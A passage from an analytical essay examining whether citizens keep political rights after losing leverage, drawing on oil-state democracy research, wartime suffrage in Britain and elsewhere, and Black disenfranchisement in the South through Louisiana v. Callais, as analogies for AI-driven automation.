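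In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and found two problems with Haber and Menaldo's analysis. First, its country-by-country approach didn't compare oil states with countries without oil. Many oil states became more democratic, but countries without oil did so much faster. Second, the long time span hid a change. From 1940 to 1980, countries with and without oil became democratic at almost the same rate, about 1.7% a year. From 1981 to 2002, the rate was 3.70% without oil and 1.56% with it. For countries producing more than $500 of oil per person, it was 0.74%.

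Andersen and Ross think the difference lies in who received the money. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies took much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments seized the companies' assets or forced them to accept new contracts, and by one estimate the governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Andersen and Ross admit they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause, because oil prices also soared in the 1970s and either change would have made rulers richer.

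All this concerns whether dictatorships become democracies. A country that never had free elections cannot show whether people keep rights they have already won.

### What oil did to democracies

In *Resource windfalls, political regimes and political stability*, Caselli and Tesei (2016) studied both kinds of country. They identified the main export commodity of 131 countries and followed its world price from 1962 to 2009. Few countries produce enough of a commodity to set its price, so a rise in the price of oil or coffee brings exporters unexpected income that their domestic politics did not cause. They then examined how each country's score changed on the Polity scale, which runs from −10 for an extreme autocracy to +10 for a full democracy.

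Windfalls had no detectable effect on democracies. In a weak autocracy, with a score of −2, a 10% rise in the price lowered the score by 1.65 points in the long run. In a stronger one, at −6, it lowered the score by 0.8, and in the most entrenched autocracies it had almost no effect. In Kazakhstan, for example, the price of oil doubled in the three years before 2002, when the president pushed through strict rules for political parties. The number of legal parties fell from nineteen to eight within a year.

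This result is evidence against the thin veneer view, which predicts that democracies should also have suffered, if more slowly. But the average country's main commodity was worth only about 7% of its national output, so most of these governments still depended heavily on their citizens' work. Caselli and Tesei still found no harm to the average democracy when they kept only the half of the sample that relied most on its commodity. But their design is better at detecting changes within a few years of a price rise than the slow decline Leicht expects.

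Some of oil's effects take decades. Tsui (2011), in *More Oil, Less Democracy*, estimates that discovering 100 billion barrels, roughly what Iraq started with, leaves a country's level of democracy almost 20 percentage points below its previous trend after thirty years. But Caselli and Tesei say Tsui's results differ between democracies and autocracies in the same way theirs do.

Oil can make elections less fair without ending them. In *Oil Windfalls and a Conditional Political Resource Curse*, Bhavnani, Fasolin and Lupu (2026) found that oil royalties helped incumbents win re-election in Brazilian municipalities with weak institutions. The royalties come from offshore oil and are allocated almost at random. But in *Ballots over Barrels*, Swenson and Schmoll concluded that oil was not the cause of democracy's deterioration in Guyana, which recently became rich in oil.

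The difference between democracies and weak autocracies may matter most for planning. A windfall that does no visible harm in a healthy democracy speeds up the decline of a regime that is already half closed. If AI income works similarly, a country would do better to repair its courts and elections before the money arrives.

### Norway and Venezuela

Norwegian men had won the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, more than fifty years before anyone found a large oil field in Norwegian waters. The country has stayed democratic ever since, through rises and falls in the price of oil. Venezuela began exporting large amounts of oil in the 1920s under a dictator, Juan Vicente Gómez, and did not become a lasting democracy until 1958.

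Venezuela only partly fits the lesson usually drawn from this contrast, that democracy should come first. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, note that oil arguably paid for decades of Venezuelan democracy. The elected government nationalised the industry in 1976, and competitive elections continued for more than twenty years. The old parties lost their dominance in the 1980s and 1990s, when oil was cheap and the state could no longer afford its promises. Hugo Chávez won the presidency in 1998, then used the oil boom of the 2000s to weaken the courts and the opposition. Decades of apparent health followed by a decline that citizens failed to reverse is roughly what a thick veneer would look like. But a fall in oil income helped start the decline, which the erosion view does not predict.

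Norway's success may also depend on incomes that people earn in the market, which AI would remove. *Why some countries are immune from the resource curse* (Aytaç, Mousseau and Örsün, 2016) links immunity to economies where people normally earn their living this way, rather than through groups that compete for the state's money. Most Norwegians have always worked and paid taxes outside the oil industry. If most of them lived on payments from the state instead, Norway would look more like the economies that lack this immunity.

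### How far oil resembles AI

Oil states have always depended on their people for soldiers, police, officials and oil workers. In December 2002, much of the staff of Venezuela's state oil company joined a general strike against Chávez, and exports almost stopped. The government held out for two months, dismissed about 18,000 employees and restarted production with loyal staff, retired workers and soldiers. If machines had been able to run the wells, it would not have needed to hold out. Full automation would replace the soldiers as well as the strikers, so it could probably give rulers more power than oil has.

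In another respect, the oil evidence overstates the danger. Most of the dictatorships in these studies had weak courts and few independent organisations before the oil money came, while a rich democracy adopting AI would already have unions, newspapers and a long habit of voting. No country has gone from needing almost all of its citizens to needing almost none, so the oil evidence cannot establish how long these institutions and habits would last.

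*Declining Oil Production Leads to More Democratic Governments* (Andersen, Hamang and Ross, 2022) offers a clue about whether people can recover rights they have lost. It covers 36 countries whose oil production peaked and then fell for at least ten years. Ten years after the peak, 33 of them were more democratic. After fifteen years, democracy scores had risen by an average of 9 percentage points relative to the general trend among these countries, and by about 13 in those that peaked after 1980. Government revenue fell soon after the peak, while protests for democracy grew and elections became more competitive.

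These countries remained much less democratic than countries without oil, but their citizens gained power when governments ran short of non-tax revenue, which fits the idea that leverage matters. This is less reassuring about AI, because oil fields run dry, while AI systems would probably keep producing more each year. A government that lived on their output might never need its citizens' taxes again.

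### Who would own the AI

Goldstein and Salib think the comparison with oil states is mistaken. They discuss the economist Hazem Beblawi's account of the rentier state, which requires that the income come from abroad and that only a small part of the population be involved in producing it. In the typical Gulf state, the government also owns the oil, so it has nobody to tax. AI would produce its income at home, and Goldstein and Salib expect it to belong to citizens. If citizens refused to pay taxes or threatened to shut down production, the state would lose revenue just as it does in a strike.

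The argument depends on who owns the AI systems, and Goldstein and Salib describe four possibilities. If the government owned one dominant system, it would closely resemble a Gulf state, except that its income would be domestic. If a few companies owned the best systems, the state would depend on those companies, and most people would have no production to shut down. If AI agents owned themselves and sold their labour, the state would depend on the agents. Ordinary citizens would have the leverage Goldstein and Salib describe only if many cheap models could do most of the valuable work and ownership was broad.

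Capital ownership today is a poor starting point because it is so concentrated. The richest tenth of American households hold almost nine tenths of the company shares owned by households, and the poorer half hold about 1%. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* expects a small fraction of people to own the capital. Goldstein and Salib reply that ownership depends partly on tax policy, since people who receive large transfers can use some of the money to buy shares. That could work if it began early, but redistribution would have to continue for years before there were enough owners to defend it.

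Broad ownership would not necessarily give people anything to withhold, either. Someone with fifty shares in an AI company cannot switch off its data centres, and the company pays its taxes whether or not she approves. A government can also seize a machine and keep it running, which it cannot easily do with a skilled worker. Leicht asks what would stop a state from taking compute away from people who had no other leverage. Governments did this to foreign oil companies in the 1970s, taking their wells once they could manage without them. Citizens would be harder to dispossess than foreign companies because they can vote, but then their property would depend on their right to vote instead of protecting it.

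Goldstein and Salib's case does not depend entirely on broad ownership of AI, because they also argue that voters could expropriate even a single company that owned all of it. They cite Norway, where the government has a large oil income but still needs voters' consent and private firms' help. Caselli and Tesei's results partly support this argument, since windfalls did no detectable harm where elections already worked.

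This also affects what citizens should ask for. A public fund that held shares in AI companies would spread the gains, but it would also make the state a large owner of its own source of revenue. Andersen and Ross associate state ownership of oil with longer-lasting dictatorships. Norway has managed such ownership safely so far, but its voters could already remove their government before oil production began.

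## Voting rights won through mass war

The British army shrank from about 3.8 million men when the First World War ended in November 1918 to about 230,000 four years later. Earlier in 1918, while it still needed those men, Parliament had given the vote to nearly all adult men and to most women over 30. They kept it after the soldiers went home, and younger women won it too in 1928. Several other countries widened the vote during or just after a mass war and never narrowed it again. These cases are the best historical evidence that people can keep their rights after losing the power that won them.

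### How an army could win its soldiers the vote

*War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) argues that a government at war has to motivate its soldiers. It can conscript men, but officers cannot watch every conscript in battle, and an army whose soldiers hold back will lose. To motivate them, the ruling elite can promise either the vote or payments after the war. It faces the same commitment problem as the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's work, except that the threat is a foreign army instead of a revolution.

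The elite also has to keep its promise once the fighting stops. Ticchi and Vindigni assume that a new war is most likely just after the last one, and that soldiers the elite has cheated will not fight hard in it.

Suppose the elite earns 100 a year and would keep 70 of it after paying either for promised benefits or for the taxes that voters would choose. With a discount factor of 0.9, keeping the promise is worth 700. If the elite breaks the promise, it keeps the full 100 until the next war, which it loses. The chance of war is 50% in the year after a war and 10% in each year of a longer peace. (The numbers are invented, but the structure follows the model.)

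| Share of income lost in a defeat | Value of breaking the promise just after a war | Value of breaking it in a long peace | What the elite promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 881 | 915 | Nothing |
| 60% | 642 | 744 | The vote |
| 90% | 463 | 616 | Payments |

In the middle row, the elite would stop the payments in a long peace, because stopping is worth 744 and continuing is worth 700. Soldiers expect this, so they insist on the vote instead. The elite has to grant it just after the war, when breaking its word is worth only 642. If defeat would mean a 90% loss, even a promise of payments is credible, and the elite prefers payments because it can keep them lower than voters would.

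Ticchi and Vindigni use this theory to explain why Germany built a welfare state without full democracy, which Acemoglu and Robinson attribute to the strength of the German left. Prussia faced strong armies on several sides, so its rulers could credibly offer social reforms, starting with the abolition of serfdom, and keep a voting system that favoured the rich. Britain and the United States, protected by the sea, extended the vote instead. Latin America fought few major wars in the twentieth century, and its elites conceded little. The paper has no independent measure of how much each country stood to lose, so these cases illustrate the theory more than they test it.

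Military service also gives people a moral claim to the vote. After the American Civil War, in which Black soldiers had fought for the Union, General Sherman said that "the hand that drops the musket cannot be denied the ballot". Politicians may have found that argument hard to answer even when they no longer needed the soldiers.

### Whether war was the cause

Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues (2018), in *The Martial Origins of Democracy*, examined 1,371 country-years in which some adult men still lacked the vote. Governments extended the vote to more men 47 times. In countries without conscription, the chance of an extension was about 1.5% a year in both war and peace. In countries with conscription, it was 2.3% in peacetime and 11.9% in wartime.

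The result is easier to explain as a bargain with soldiers than as a response to fear of them. Conscripts are most dangerous to their own government when they come home with military training, so a frightened elite might concede other democratic reforms at that point. But Ingesson and colleagues found no link between conscription and transitions to democracy, even just after wars.

*Conquered or Granted?* (Przeworski, 2009) uses worldwide data and reaches a different conclusion, that the poor won the vote by threatening revolution. Przeworski tested Ticchi and Vindigni's theory directly and found that the size of the armed forces "never matters". He and Ingesson and colleagues could both be right, because a large army may consist of professionals, and Ingesson and colleagues looked at conscription and war together. In *Workers of the World, Unite!*, Aidt and Jensen (2014) found robust evidence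 that the threat of revolution helped extend the vote in Europe between 1820 and 1938, and some evidence that war did.

Ticchi and Vindigni's list of wartime reforms includes reforms in Denmark, the Netherlands and Sweden, which all stayed neutral in the First World War. Swedish and Dutch politicians did not need to reward men for fighting, but they had just watched a revolution in Germany.

Women's suffrage needs a partly separate explanation, because hardly any states conscripted women. Hicks (2013), in *War and the political zeitgeist*, found that in the twentieth century, countries that fought foreign wars were more than twice as likely to give women the vote afterwards. Hicks links this to national unity, ideological fervour and a wish to impress other countries.

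The political scientist Dawn Teele puts more weight on elections. In *Forging the Franchise*, which covers Britain, France and the United States, Teele argues that politicians gave women the vote when they needed new supporters and a broad women's movement could show them where to find some. In *Women & the Vote* (2020), Teele calculates that 44% of countries enfranchised women gradually, after some men could already vote, and applies the electoral argument to these countries. In another 28%, a colonial power or a conqueror imposed women's suffrage. War mattered in some of those cases too, but suffrage was not a reward for women's service.

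### Britain's Representation of the People Act

Before 1918, about four in ten British men could not vote. Some were too poor to qualify, and others had not lived at one address long enough. The residence rule would have shut out many soldiers. The 1918 Act removed the property test for men and let servicemen vote from the age of 19. Women had to be over 30 and meet a small property qualification, either themselves or through their husbands. The electorate rose from 8 million to 21 million, or about three quarters of adults, according to Ticchi and Vindigni. Roughly 8.5 million of the new voters were women.

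Parliament clearly had military service in mind. It passed the Act in February 1918, while the war was still undecided, and took the vote away from most conscientious objectors for five years.

Rewarding war service explains the rules for women much less well. Most of the women who made shells were under 30, so the Act left them out. Teele explains the age and property limits as a concession to conservative politicians, who wanted to give the vote only to women who seemed likely to support them. Women's organisations had also allied with Labour before the war. From 1912, suffragists who had backed the Liberals gave Labour money for its election campaigns in return for a promise to push for reform, as Teele describes in *Ordinary Democratization* (2014). In *Militancy shines on the big screen* (2015), Teele calls this alliance central to women's inclusion in the Act.

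The years after demobilisation are a better test of whether voting rights last. The General Strike of 1926 collapsed after nine days, and in 1927 Parliament banned most sympathy strikes. Although workers had lost leverage, a Conservative government extended the vote to about five million more women in 1928. This suggests that political rights did not closely follow leverage.

### Where service won little

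France raised a mass army in 1793 and adopted a constitution that gave all men the vote. That constitution never came into force. Its replacement in 1795 brought back a tax qualification but exempted men who had fought in a military campaign.

During the First World War, France called up about a fifth of its population, and women took over many of the men's jobs. The lower house voted for women's suffrage in 1919, but the Senate rejected it in 1922, and French women did not gain the vote until 1944. Many republican senators feared that women would vote as the Church told them to, which is the kind of electoral calculation Teele describes.

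More than a million Indians served overseas for Britain in the same war. The 1919 reforms gave the vote to only a small minority of Indians and left the police under officials those voters could not remove.

Voting rights were most clearly reversed in Germany and Italy. The Kaiser promised in 1917 to reform Prussia's unequal voting system after the war, but Prussians got an equal vote only through defeat and revolution. Free elections in Germany lasted until 1933. Italy had given all adult men the vote by 1919, and Mussolini came to power three years later. Many veterans joined the movements that destroyed both democracies, so military service did not reliably produce defenders of the vote. A reduced need for soldiers doesn't easily explain either reversal, because both dictatorships went on to conscript millions of men.

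### What happened to taxes on the rich

Mass war also won people a less durable concession, higher taxes on the rich. Before 1914, no country taxed its highest earners' income at more than 10%. Countries that mobilized mass armies for the First World War raised their top rates above 70%, according to Stanford News Service's *Higher taxes for the rich driven by mass mobilizations, changing beliefs*, an interview with the political scientist Kenneth Scheve.

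Scheve and Stasavage (2010), in *The Conscription of Wealth*, attribute the change to demands for fairness. The state had conscripted young men, many of them poor, while richer people stayed at home and sometimes profited from the war, so voters wanted the rich to pay in money. *Democracy, War, and Wealth* (Scheve and Stasavage, 2012) examines two centuries of inheritance taxes and finds very strong evidence that mass mobilisation raised them, but little evidence that wider suffrage did.

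Governments also had enormous war debts, which could explain the taxes without any appeal to fairness. Tchaouchev (2025), in *The Costs of War*, addresses this by comparing constituencies within Britain, which shared the national debt but had different death rates. Tchaouchev used the home addresses of 839,626 dead soldiers to estimate the share of each constituency's conscripts who had died. For each extra percentage point in that death rate, left-wing parties gained about 0.47 percentage points of the vote between 1918 and 1935. MPs from harder-hit constituencies were also more likely to support progressive taxes in Commons votes, and the effect was strongest among Conservatives. Debt may still have mattered, but voters evidently turned a wartime grievance into policy through elections.

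Dorr and Shin (2020), in *War, inequality, and taxation*, studied up to 18 countries and found that mass war raised taxes on the rich only where elites lacked the economic resources to prevent it.

The armies behind these demands depended on a particular stage of technology. In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army* (2012), Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage collected figures on thirteen great powers between 1600 and 2000. Before railways, an army had to live largely off the land it marched through, so an army of millions would soon have starved. Trains could supply armies of 10% or more of the population. Later, guided missiles let states destroy distant targets without sending soldiers near them. Great powers at war had about 1.7% of their people in the armed forces in the nineteenth century and 3.4% in the twentieth, with a peak of 16%. A country's mobilisation rose with the length of its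 railways and fell once it had cruise missiles. Onorato and colleagues found no clear jump after the French Revolution, which many scholars credit with inventing the mass army.

American figures show how taxes changed as the army grew and shrank:

| Year | Share of Americans in the armed forces | Top rate of federal income tax |
|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 0.2% | 7% |
| 1918 | 3% | 77% |
| 1925 | 0.2% | 25% |
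| 1945 | 9% | 94% |
| 1963 | 1.4% | 91% |
| 1988 | 0.9% | 28% |
| 2026 | 0.4% | 37% |

Few people paid these top rates on much of their income, so the table exaggerates how heavily the rich were taxed. It still shows that the top rate fell by two thirds within seven years of the First World War but barely moved for eighteen years after the Second. Marginal Revolution's *Does war drive progressive income taxation?* (2015) quotes research by Juliana Londoño Vélez, who found across many rich countries that wartime increases in progressive taxation persisted after the wars ended. So high top rates could persist to some extent on their own, though they did not survive the 1980s.

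EuropeNow's *Taxing the Rich*, a review of Scheve and Stasavage's book of that name, explains that supporters of these taxes had to defend their position once memories of the wars faded. Fading memories probably weren't the only reason. By the 1980s, rich people could move their money abroad more easily, and many economists had come to believe that high rates discouraged work and investment.

### Why the vote lasted longer than the tax

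A British government that wanted to take the vote from working-class men in 1925 would have had to pass the bill before the next election, while those men could still vote against it. Every party had begun to compete for their support, so even Conservatives had seats to lose. By contrast, a cut in the top rate of tax takes nothing visible from most voters, and a government can make it a few points at a time. British income tax also lapses unless Parliament renews it every year, so its opponents get a regular chance to reduce it.

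The case for the tax also weakened over time, because a tax that compensates for wartime sacrifice is harder to justify to people who never saw the war. But the vote soon stopped depending on service, and many of the women who gained it in 1928 had been children in 1918.

A less comforting explanation is that the vote survived because the rich came to tolerate it. Universal suffrage did not stop Congress from cutting the top income tax rate from 91% to 28%. If elites can offset the vote with money, as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, they have little reason to abolish it. But voters kept some of their gains. Social spending continued to grow in most rich countries while top tax rates fell, though much of the money came from taxes on ordinary workers.

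### Where the soldiers' leverage went

Britain still needed the soldiers who left the army in 1919. They went back to mines, railways and factories, and paid taxes on what they earned and bought. British trade unions grew from about 4 million members in 1914 to more than 8 million in 1920. In 1921, the country lost about 86 million working days to strikes and lockouts. A government that tried to take back the vote would have faced many of the same men, who could now stop the coal supply. The country still depended on their work even after the General Strike failed.

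The history of mass war therefore shows that people can keep a right after losing one kind of leverage, as long as they still have another. If AI took over both military and civilian work, soldiers who came home would not be needed as workers either.

British women come closer to a test. Many lost their wartime jobs when the men returned, and by 1921 a smaller share of women had paid work than in 1911. They kept the vote anyway, and won it on equal terms in 1928. They still had some leverage, since employers needed women in the textile mills and families depended on their unpaid work, but they did not keep the vote by striking. After 1928, women made up more than half of the electorate, so no party could easily propose to disenfranchise them.

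## Black suffrage after the American Civil War

Black men in the American South also won the vote after a mass war, but almost all of them had lost it by the early 1900s. Since 1870, the Fifteenth Amendment has forbidden states to deny anyone the vote because of race. It was never repealed, yet most Black Southerners could not vote until the 1960s. This case supports the erosion view more than any other.

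### How Black Southerners won the vote

Nearly 200,000 Black men fought for the Union, as Justice Elena Kagan notes in her dissent from *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a U.S. Supreme Court ruling on voting rights. But most of them had left the army by 1867, when Congress acted to give Black Southerners the vote.

White Southerners elected governments that rejected the Fourteenth Amendment, which made nearly everyone born in the United States a citizen. Congress responded with the Reconstruction Acts, which put ten states under military rule and had the army register adult men of every race to vote. A state could send members to Congress again only after it had written a new constitution and ratified the amendment.

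*The Missing and Misplaced History in Shelby County, Alabama v. Holder* (Medina, 2015) reports that 82,907 of the 127,639 men who registered in Louisiana were Black. Across the South, 258 of the 1,027 delegates who wrote the new constitutions were Black men, according to the Equal Justice Initiative.

The Republicans who controlled Congress had their own reasons to protect Black voters. Ulysses Grant won the popular vote for president by about 300,000 votes in 1868, and he probably owed that margin to Black Southerners.

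### What federal troops added

Chacón, Jensen and Yntiso (2021), in *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, tested how much Black men's new right to vote depended on soldiers. They compared the locations of army posts between 1868 and 1878 with the home counties of more than a thousand Black men who won seats in state legislatures and constitutional conventions. Counties with troops elected more Black men to these bodies.

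The army might have stationed soldiers where Black voters were already well organised, which would produce the same pattern. To address this, Chacón and colleagues used the rapid shrinking of the occupation. According to Broadstreet's *Sustaining Democracy with Force*, a summary by one of the researchers, the number of posts fell from roughly 200 in 1871 to 70 by 1876, mostly because Congress cut the force. Many counties therefore lost their soldiers for reasons largely unrelated to local politics. The army still chose which posts to close, so the comparison is not a perfect experiment.

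Chacón and colleagues regard their result as evidence for Acemoglu and Robinson's theory that elites can use their actual power to offset other people's new right to vote. White landowners had money, weapons and control over jobs, and nearby soldiers made it harder for them to use these against voters.

### How federal protection ended

The courts weakened enforcement before the last troops left. In 1873, white paramilitaries killed dozens of Black men in Colfax, Louisiana, after a disputed election. Federal prosecutors charged about a hundred of the attackers and convicted three. In 1876 the Supreme Court threw out the convictions, partly because prosecutors had not alleged that the attackers acted because of race. The Court held that the Constitution "has not conferred the right of suffrage upon any one" and protected people only against racial discrimination in voting.

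President Rutherford Hayes ended military support for the last Republican governments in the South in 1877. Federal officials still had some legal power to protect voters. In 1884, as Medina recounts, the Supreme Court upheld the convictions of Georgians who had beaten a Black man for voting. But Republicans were losing interest in using that power. A bill to supervise Southern elections passed the House in 1890 but failed in the Senate. In 1894, a Democratic Congress repealed most of the enforcement laws. Two years later, the Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress with hardly any Southern support.

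Many Black men in Louisiana were still registered to vote after the troops left. In 1888, eleven years after the withdrawal, the state's voter rolls listed 128,150 Black men and 125,407 white men. But Black suffrage still needed federal protection, because Democratic officials were stuffing ballot boxes and "losing" Republican votes, according to 64 Parishes' *Louisiana Constitution of 1898*. Even so, the long delay followed by a sudden collapse resembles Leicht's "thick veneer".

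### Laws that never mentioned race

The Fifteenth Amendment forbids the United States and the states to deny the vote "on account of race, color, or previous condition of servitude". States could therefore still exclude people for being poor or illiterate. Mississippi adopted a new constitution that did so in 1890, and other Southern states followed over the next two decades. One of the leaders of Louisiana's 1898 convention said, "We met here to establish the supremacy of the white race", but the text the delegates adopted applied to voters of every race.

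| Device | What the rule required | How it avoided the amendment's wording |
|---|---|---|
| Poll tax | Voters paid a dollar a year in Louisiana and showed receipts for the two previous years | Everyone owed the same tax, but many Black farm workers rarely had cash |
| Literacy test | Applicants satisfied the local registrar that they could read and write | The registrar could fail Black applicants and pass white ones |
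| Property alternative | Men with $300 of taxable property could skip the literacy test | It helped illiterate men with property, who were mostly white |
| Grandfather clause | Men who could vote on 1 January 1867, and their sons and grandsons, could skip the literacy and property tests | It used a date just before Black men could vote in Louisiana |
| White primary | The Democratic Party let only white people choose its candidates | Its defenders could call the party a private body, which the amendment does not bind |

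The literacy test excluded Black voters effectively because officials had so much discretion. The grandfather clause gave them less, and 111 Black Louisianans registered under it by declaring that their fathers were white voters.

In 1902 David Ryanes, a former slave who had been a registered voter for thirty years, challenged the Louisiana rules in court. According to Medina, the judge had been a delegate to the convention that wrote them, and the convention's president appeared as a lawyer for the defence. Ryanes's lawyer offered the convention's own journal as proof that its purpose was to disfranchise Black citizens. The judge refused to consider the journal because he considered the constitution's wording clear, and he dismissed the case. The state supreme court then ruled that it had no power to hear the appeal.

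Federal courts also gave Black voters little help. The Supreme Court accepted Mississippi's voting rules in 1898. Five years later, it told Black voters in Alabama that relief from a political wrong committed by a whole state had to come from the state's people or from the political branches in Washington. Congress never applied the Fourteenth Amendment's penalty, which would have taken seats in the House of Representatives from states that disfranchised adult male citizens.

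### Whether the laws or the violence came first

The Louisiana rolls show when people lost the vote:

| Date | Black registered voters | White registered voters |
|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 128,150 | 125,407 |
| 1896 | 130,344 | 164,088 |
| January 1898 | 12,902 | 74,133 |
| 1900 | 5,320 | 125,437 |

Medina takes the 1896 and 1900 figures from records that Ryanes's lawyer submitted to the court. *The Louisiana Story* confirms the low point of January 1898, but dates the previous row to 1897. Only 1,342 Black voters remained by 1904.

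About 94% of this collapse between 1896 and 1900 came before the 1898 constitutional convention met, though writers often blame the constitution for it. Ordinary registration laws, which a simple majority of legislators could pass, had removed nine tenths of Black voters and more than half of white ones. The remaining voters then approved the convention by 36,178 votes to 7,578. The delegates put the new constitution into force without a popular vote. It let many white men back onto the rolls, while the remaining Black registration fell by more than half.

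Historians have long argued about whether violence and fraud or the later legal restrictions did more to disenfranchise Black voters across the South, a dispute Jones, Troesken and Walsh (2024) describe in *Disenfranchisement*. V. O. Key argued in 1949 that the new constitutions mostly confirmed what violence and fraud had already achieved, whereas J. Morgan Kousser argued in 1974 that the laws were very important. By one estimate, from History Matters, the restrictions together reduced overall voting by more than a third and Black voting by almost two thirds.

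Jones and colleagues assembled voting data for 841 counties in ten Southern states, mostly for 1876 to 1912. Nobody counted ballots by race, so they examined whether turnout fell more in counties with larger Black populations when a state changed its laws. They found that Black turnout dropped sharply in the years before poll taxes and literacy tests, and more slowly afterwards. Some of the early drop came from ballot rules. For example, several states made voters put a separate ballot for each office into the right box, and banned the party symbols that helped people who could not read.

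In Mississippi, turnout in 1876 was about 75% even in counties where most eligible voters were Black. By 1896, the trend across counties implied zero turnout in a county where everyone was Black. Registration had also collapsed, with fewer than 9,000 of the state's 147,000 Black citizens of voting age on the rolls after 1890, according to the Center for History and New Media's *One Vote Less*.

This fits Key's account better than Kousser's, although Louisiana shows that an ordinary law could do as much damage as a constitution. The order also made political sense, because amending a state constitution usually took a supermajority or a special convention, which Democrats could not win while large numbers of Black men were voting. Once Democrats had suppressed those votes, the same requirements protected the new rules against repeal.

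### How officials revived an old restriction

The Supreme Court struck down grandfather clauses in 1915, so in 1921 Louisiana began requiring applicants for voter registration to give a "reasonable interpretation" of a passage from the state or federal constitution. Registrars mostly ignored this understanding clause at first, because the white primary already kept Black voters out of the only elections that mattered.

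The U.S. Supreme Court banned white primaries in 1944. Over the next twelve years, the Black share of Louisiana's registered voters rose from 0.2% to about 15%. Registrars in at least 21 parishes (counties) then began applying the understanding clause. In *Louisiana v. United States* (1965), the Court noted that Black registration in those parishes had fallen from 25,361 to 10,351 while white registration rose. It called the clause "not a test, but a trap" and struck it down.

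Officials ignored the clause for more than two decades before some parishes began enforcing it. The political scientists Luke Keele, William Cubbison and Ismail White compared these parishes with those that did not enforce it. They estimate that the clause reduced Black registration by over 30% and white registration by only 2.5%, according to Democracy Docket's *How Louisiana Disenfranchised Black Voters for Over a Century*. The enforcing parishes tended to have larger Black populations, so they might have differed in other ways. But Black registration there jumped by about 30% after federal law ended enforcement in 1965, which is good evidence that the clause was responsible.

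### Why being needed did not protect the vote

Southern planters depended on Black workers throughout these years. Black families grew much of the region's cotton and cut most of Louisiana's sugar cane, and planters had no machines that could replace them. In the leverage formula, Black workers' *c* was high and their *r* was near zero. They lost the vote anyway because planters and officials kept them from acting together, which kept their *a* very low.

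In November 1887, about 10,000 sugar workers in southern Louisiana, nearly all of them Black, went on strike during the harvest, when delay could ruin the crop. The governor sent in the militia, and armed white men later massacred strikers in Thibodaux. The survivors went back to work on the planters' terms.

Planters' dependence on Black labour may even have helped cause Black men to lose the vote. A planter who relied on cheap tenant labour had good reason to fear a sheriff or judge his tenants had elected. The landowners in Acemoglu and Robinson's model behave the same way.

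Black Southerners had some organisation, through churches, Republican clubs and unions, but this wasn't enough to secure their right to vote. In North Carolina, Black Republicans and white Populists together won control of the legislature in 1894. Democrats took it back four years later, after a campaign of racist propaganda and intimidation, and disfranchised most Black voters soon afterwards. Organisation made Black voters powerful for a while, but it also gave their opponents a stronger motive to take away their vote.

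Owning land would have given Black voters more freedom to vote as they wished, because a landlord could evict a tenant for voting Republican. The federal government had promised land to some freed people, then taken it back. New Orleans, which had an established Black middle class with its own lawyers and newspapers, gives a rough idea of how much property and education could help. By Medina's figures, the city kept about 11% of its Black registered voters between 1896 and 1900, compared with about 3% in the rest of the state. Even with this advantage, the city had fewer than 1,500 Black voters left.

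Arms helped most when a government supported the people who carried them. In late 1868, the governor of Arkansas declared martial law and used a militia that included many freedmen to suppress the Ku Klux Klan. The Black men who defended the courthouse at Colfax had guns too, but they faced a larger force with a cannon, and no troops arrived in time.

Black Southerners regained the vote as planters were ceasing to need their labor. Machines harvested less than a tenth of American cotton in 1950 and nearly all of it by 1970. This is hard to reconcile with any theory in which rights simply follow a group's economic importance. Part of the explanation is that about six million Black people left the South between 1910 and 1970, mostly for Northern and Western cities where they could vote. National politicians in both parties came to want their support, which gave Black Americans leverage over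 the federal government while those still in the South were losing leverage over planters.

### The Voting Rights Act

Congress had tried to protect Black voters through lawsuits, with laws in 1957, 1960 and 1964. Whenever a court banned one restriction, a state could adopt another, and challenging it required a new lawsuit.

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 followed the police attack on marchers in Selma, Alabama. Section 5 required states and counties with a history of suppressing votes to get federal approval before changing any voting rule, a process called preclearance. Previously, a new discriminatory rule could stay in force for years while its victims fought it in court. Section 2 banned racial discrimination in voting nationwide, and in 1982 Congress extended it to rules with discriminatory results, regardless of intent.

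In the five years after the Voting Rights Act passed in 1965, almost as many Black people registered to vote in six Southern states as in the whole century before, according to Justice Kagan's dissent.

Some states then weakened Black votes instead of preventing them. A legislature could divide a Black community among several districts so that it was a minority in each, or a city could replace district elections with citywide ones. Section 5 blocked many such changes, and Section 2 allowed voters to sue over others.

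### Shelby County and Callais

In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed preclearance, because it relied on conditions from the 1960s and 1970s. Section 5 remains law but has had almost no effect since, because Congress has not passed a new formula. Texas announced within hours of the ruling that it would enforce a voter identification law that a federal court had blocked under Section 5.

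*Louisiana v. Callais* narrowed Section 2. In 2022, Louisiana drew a congressional map with one majority-Black district out of six, although about a third of the state's people are Black. A federal judge found that the map probably broke the law, and the state drew a second majority-Black district. Other voters then sued, arguing that the new map discriminated by race. On 29 April 2026, the Court agreed with them, six to three.

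Voters who challenge a map under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act must now show evidence supporting a strong inference of intentional racial discrimination. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) explains that they will lose if either race or party politics could account for how a district was drawn. This test is hard to meet in the South, where most Black voters support Democrats and a legislature can say that it was only trying to help Republicans. Challengers must also offer an alternative map, drawn without using race, that meets the state's political goals.

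Justice Samuel Alito argued for the majority that the Fifteenth Amendment bans only intentional discrimination, so Congress cannot use it to ban anything more. He added that Southern society has changed greatly since the 1960s, and that a looser test would let Democrats present partisan complaints as racial ones. Kagan replied that proving a discriminatory motive is "well-nigh impossible", which is why Congress rejected an intent test in 1982.

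A month after the *Callais* ruling, Louisiana adopted a map that removed a majority-Black district to give Republicans another seat, according to PBS News' *Louisiana passes new congressional map to eliminate majority-Black district* (2026). In Mississippi, Black voters had won a lawsuit that was supposed to lead to special elections for the state supreme court under fairer maps. *How the U.S. Supreme Court Erased a Key Voting Rights Win* (Bedillion, 2026) reports that *Callais* undid that victory.

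These rulings are much less severe than the disfranchisement of 1898. Black Louisianans can still register, vote and help choose statewide officials, which their great-grandparents could not do. Even under an intent test, judges willing to look at the evidence should have struck down the 1898 constitution, because its drafters announced their purpose. But the retreat since 2013 shows that a revived right can lose some of its practical protection without any change to the amendment behind it.

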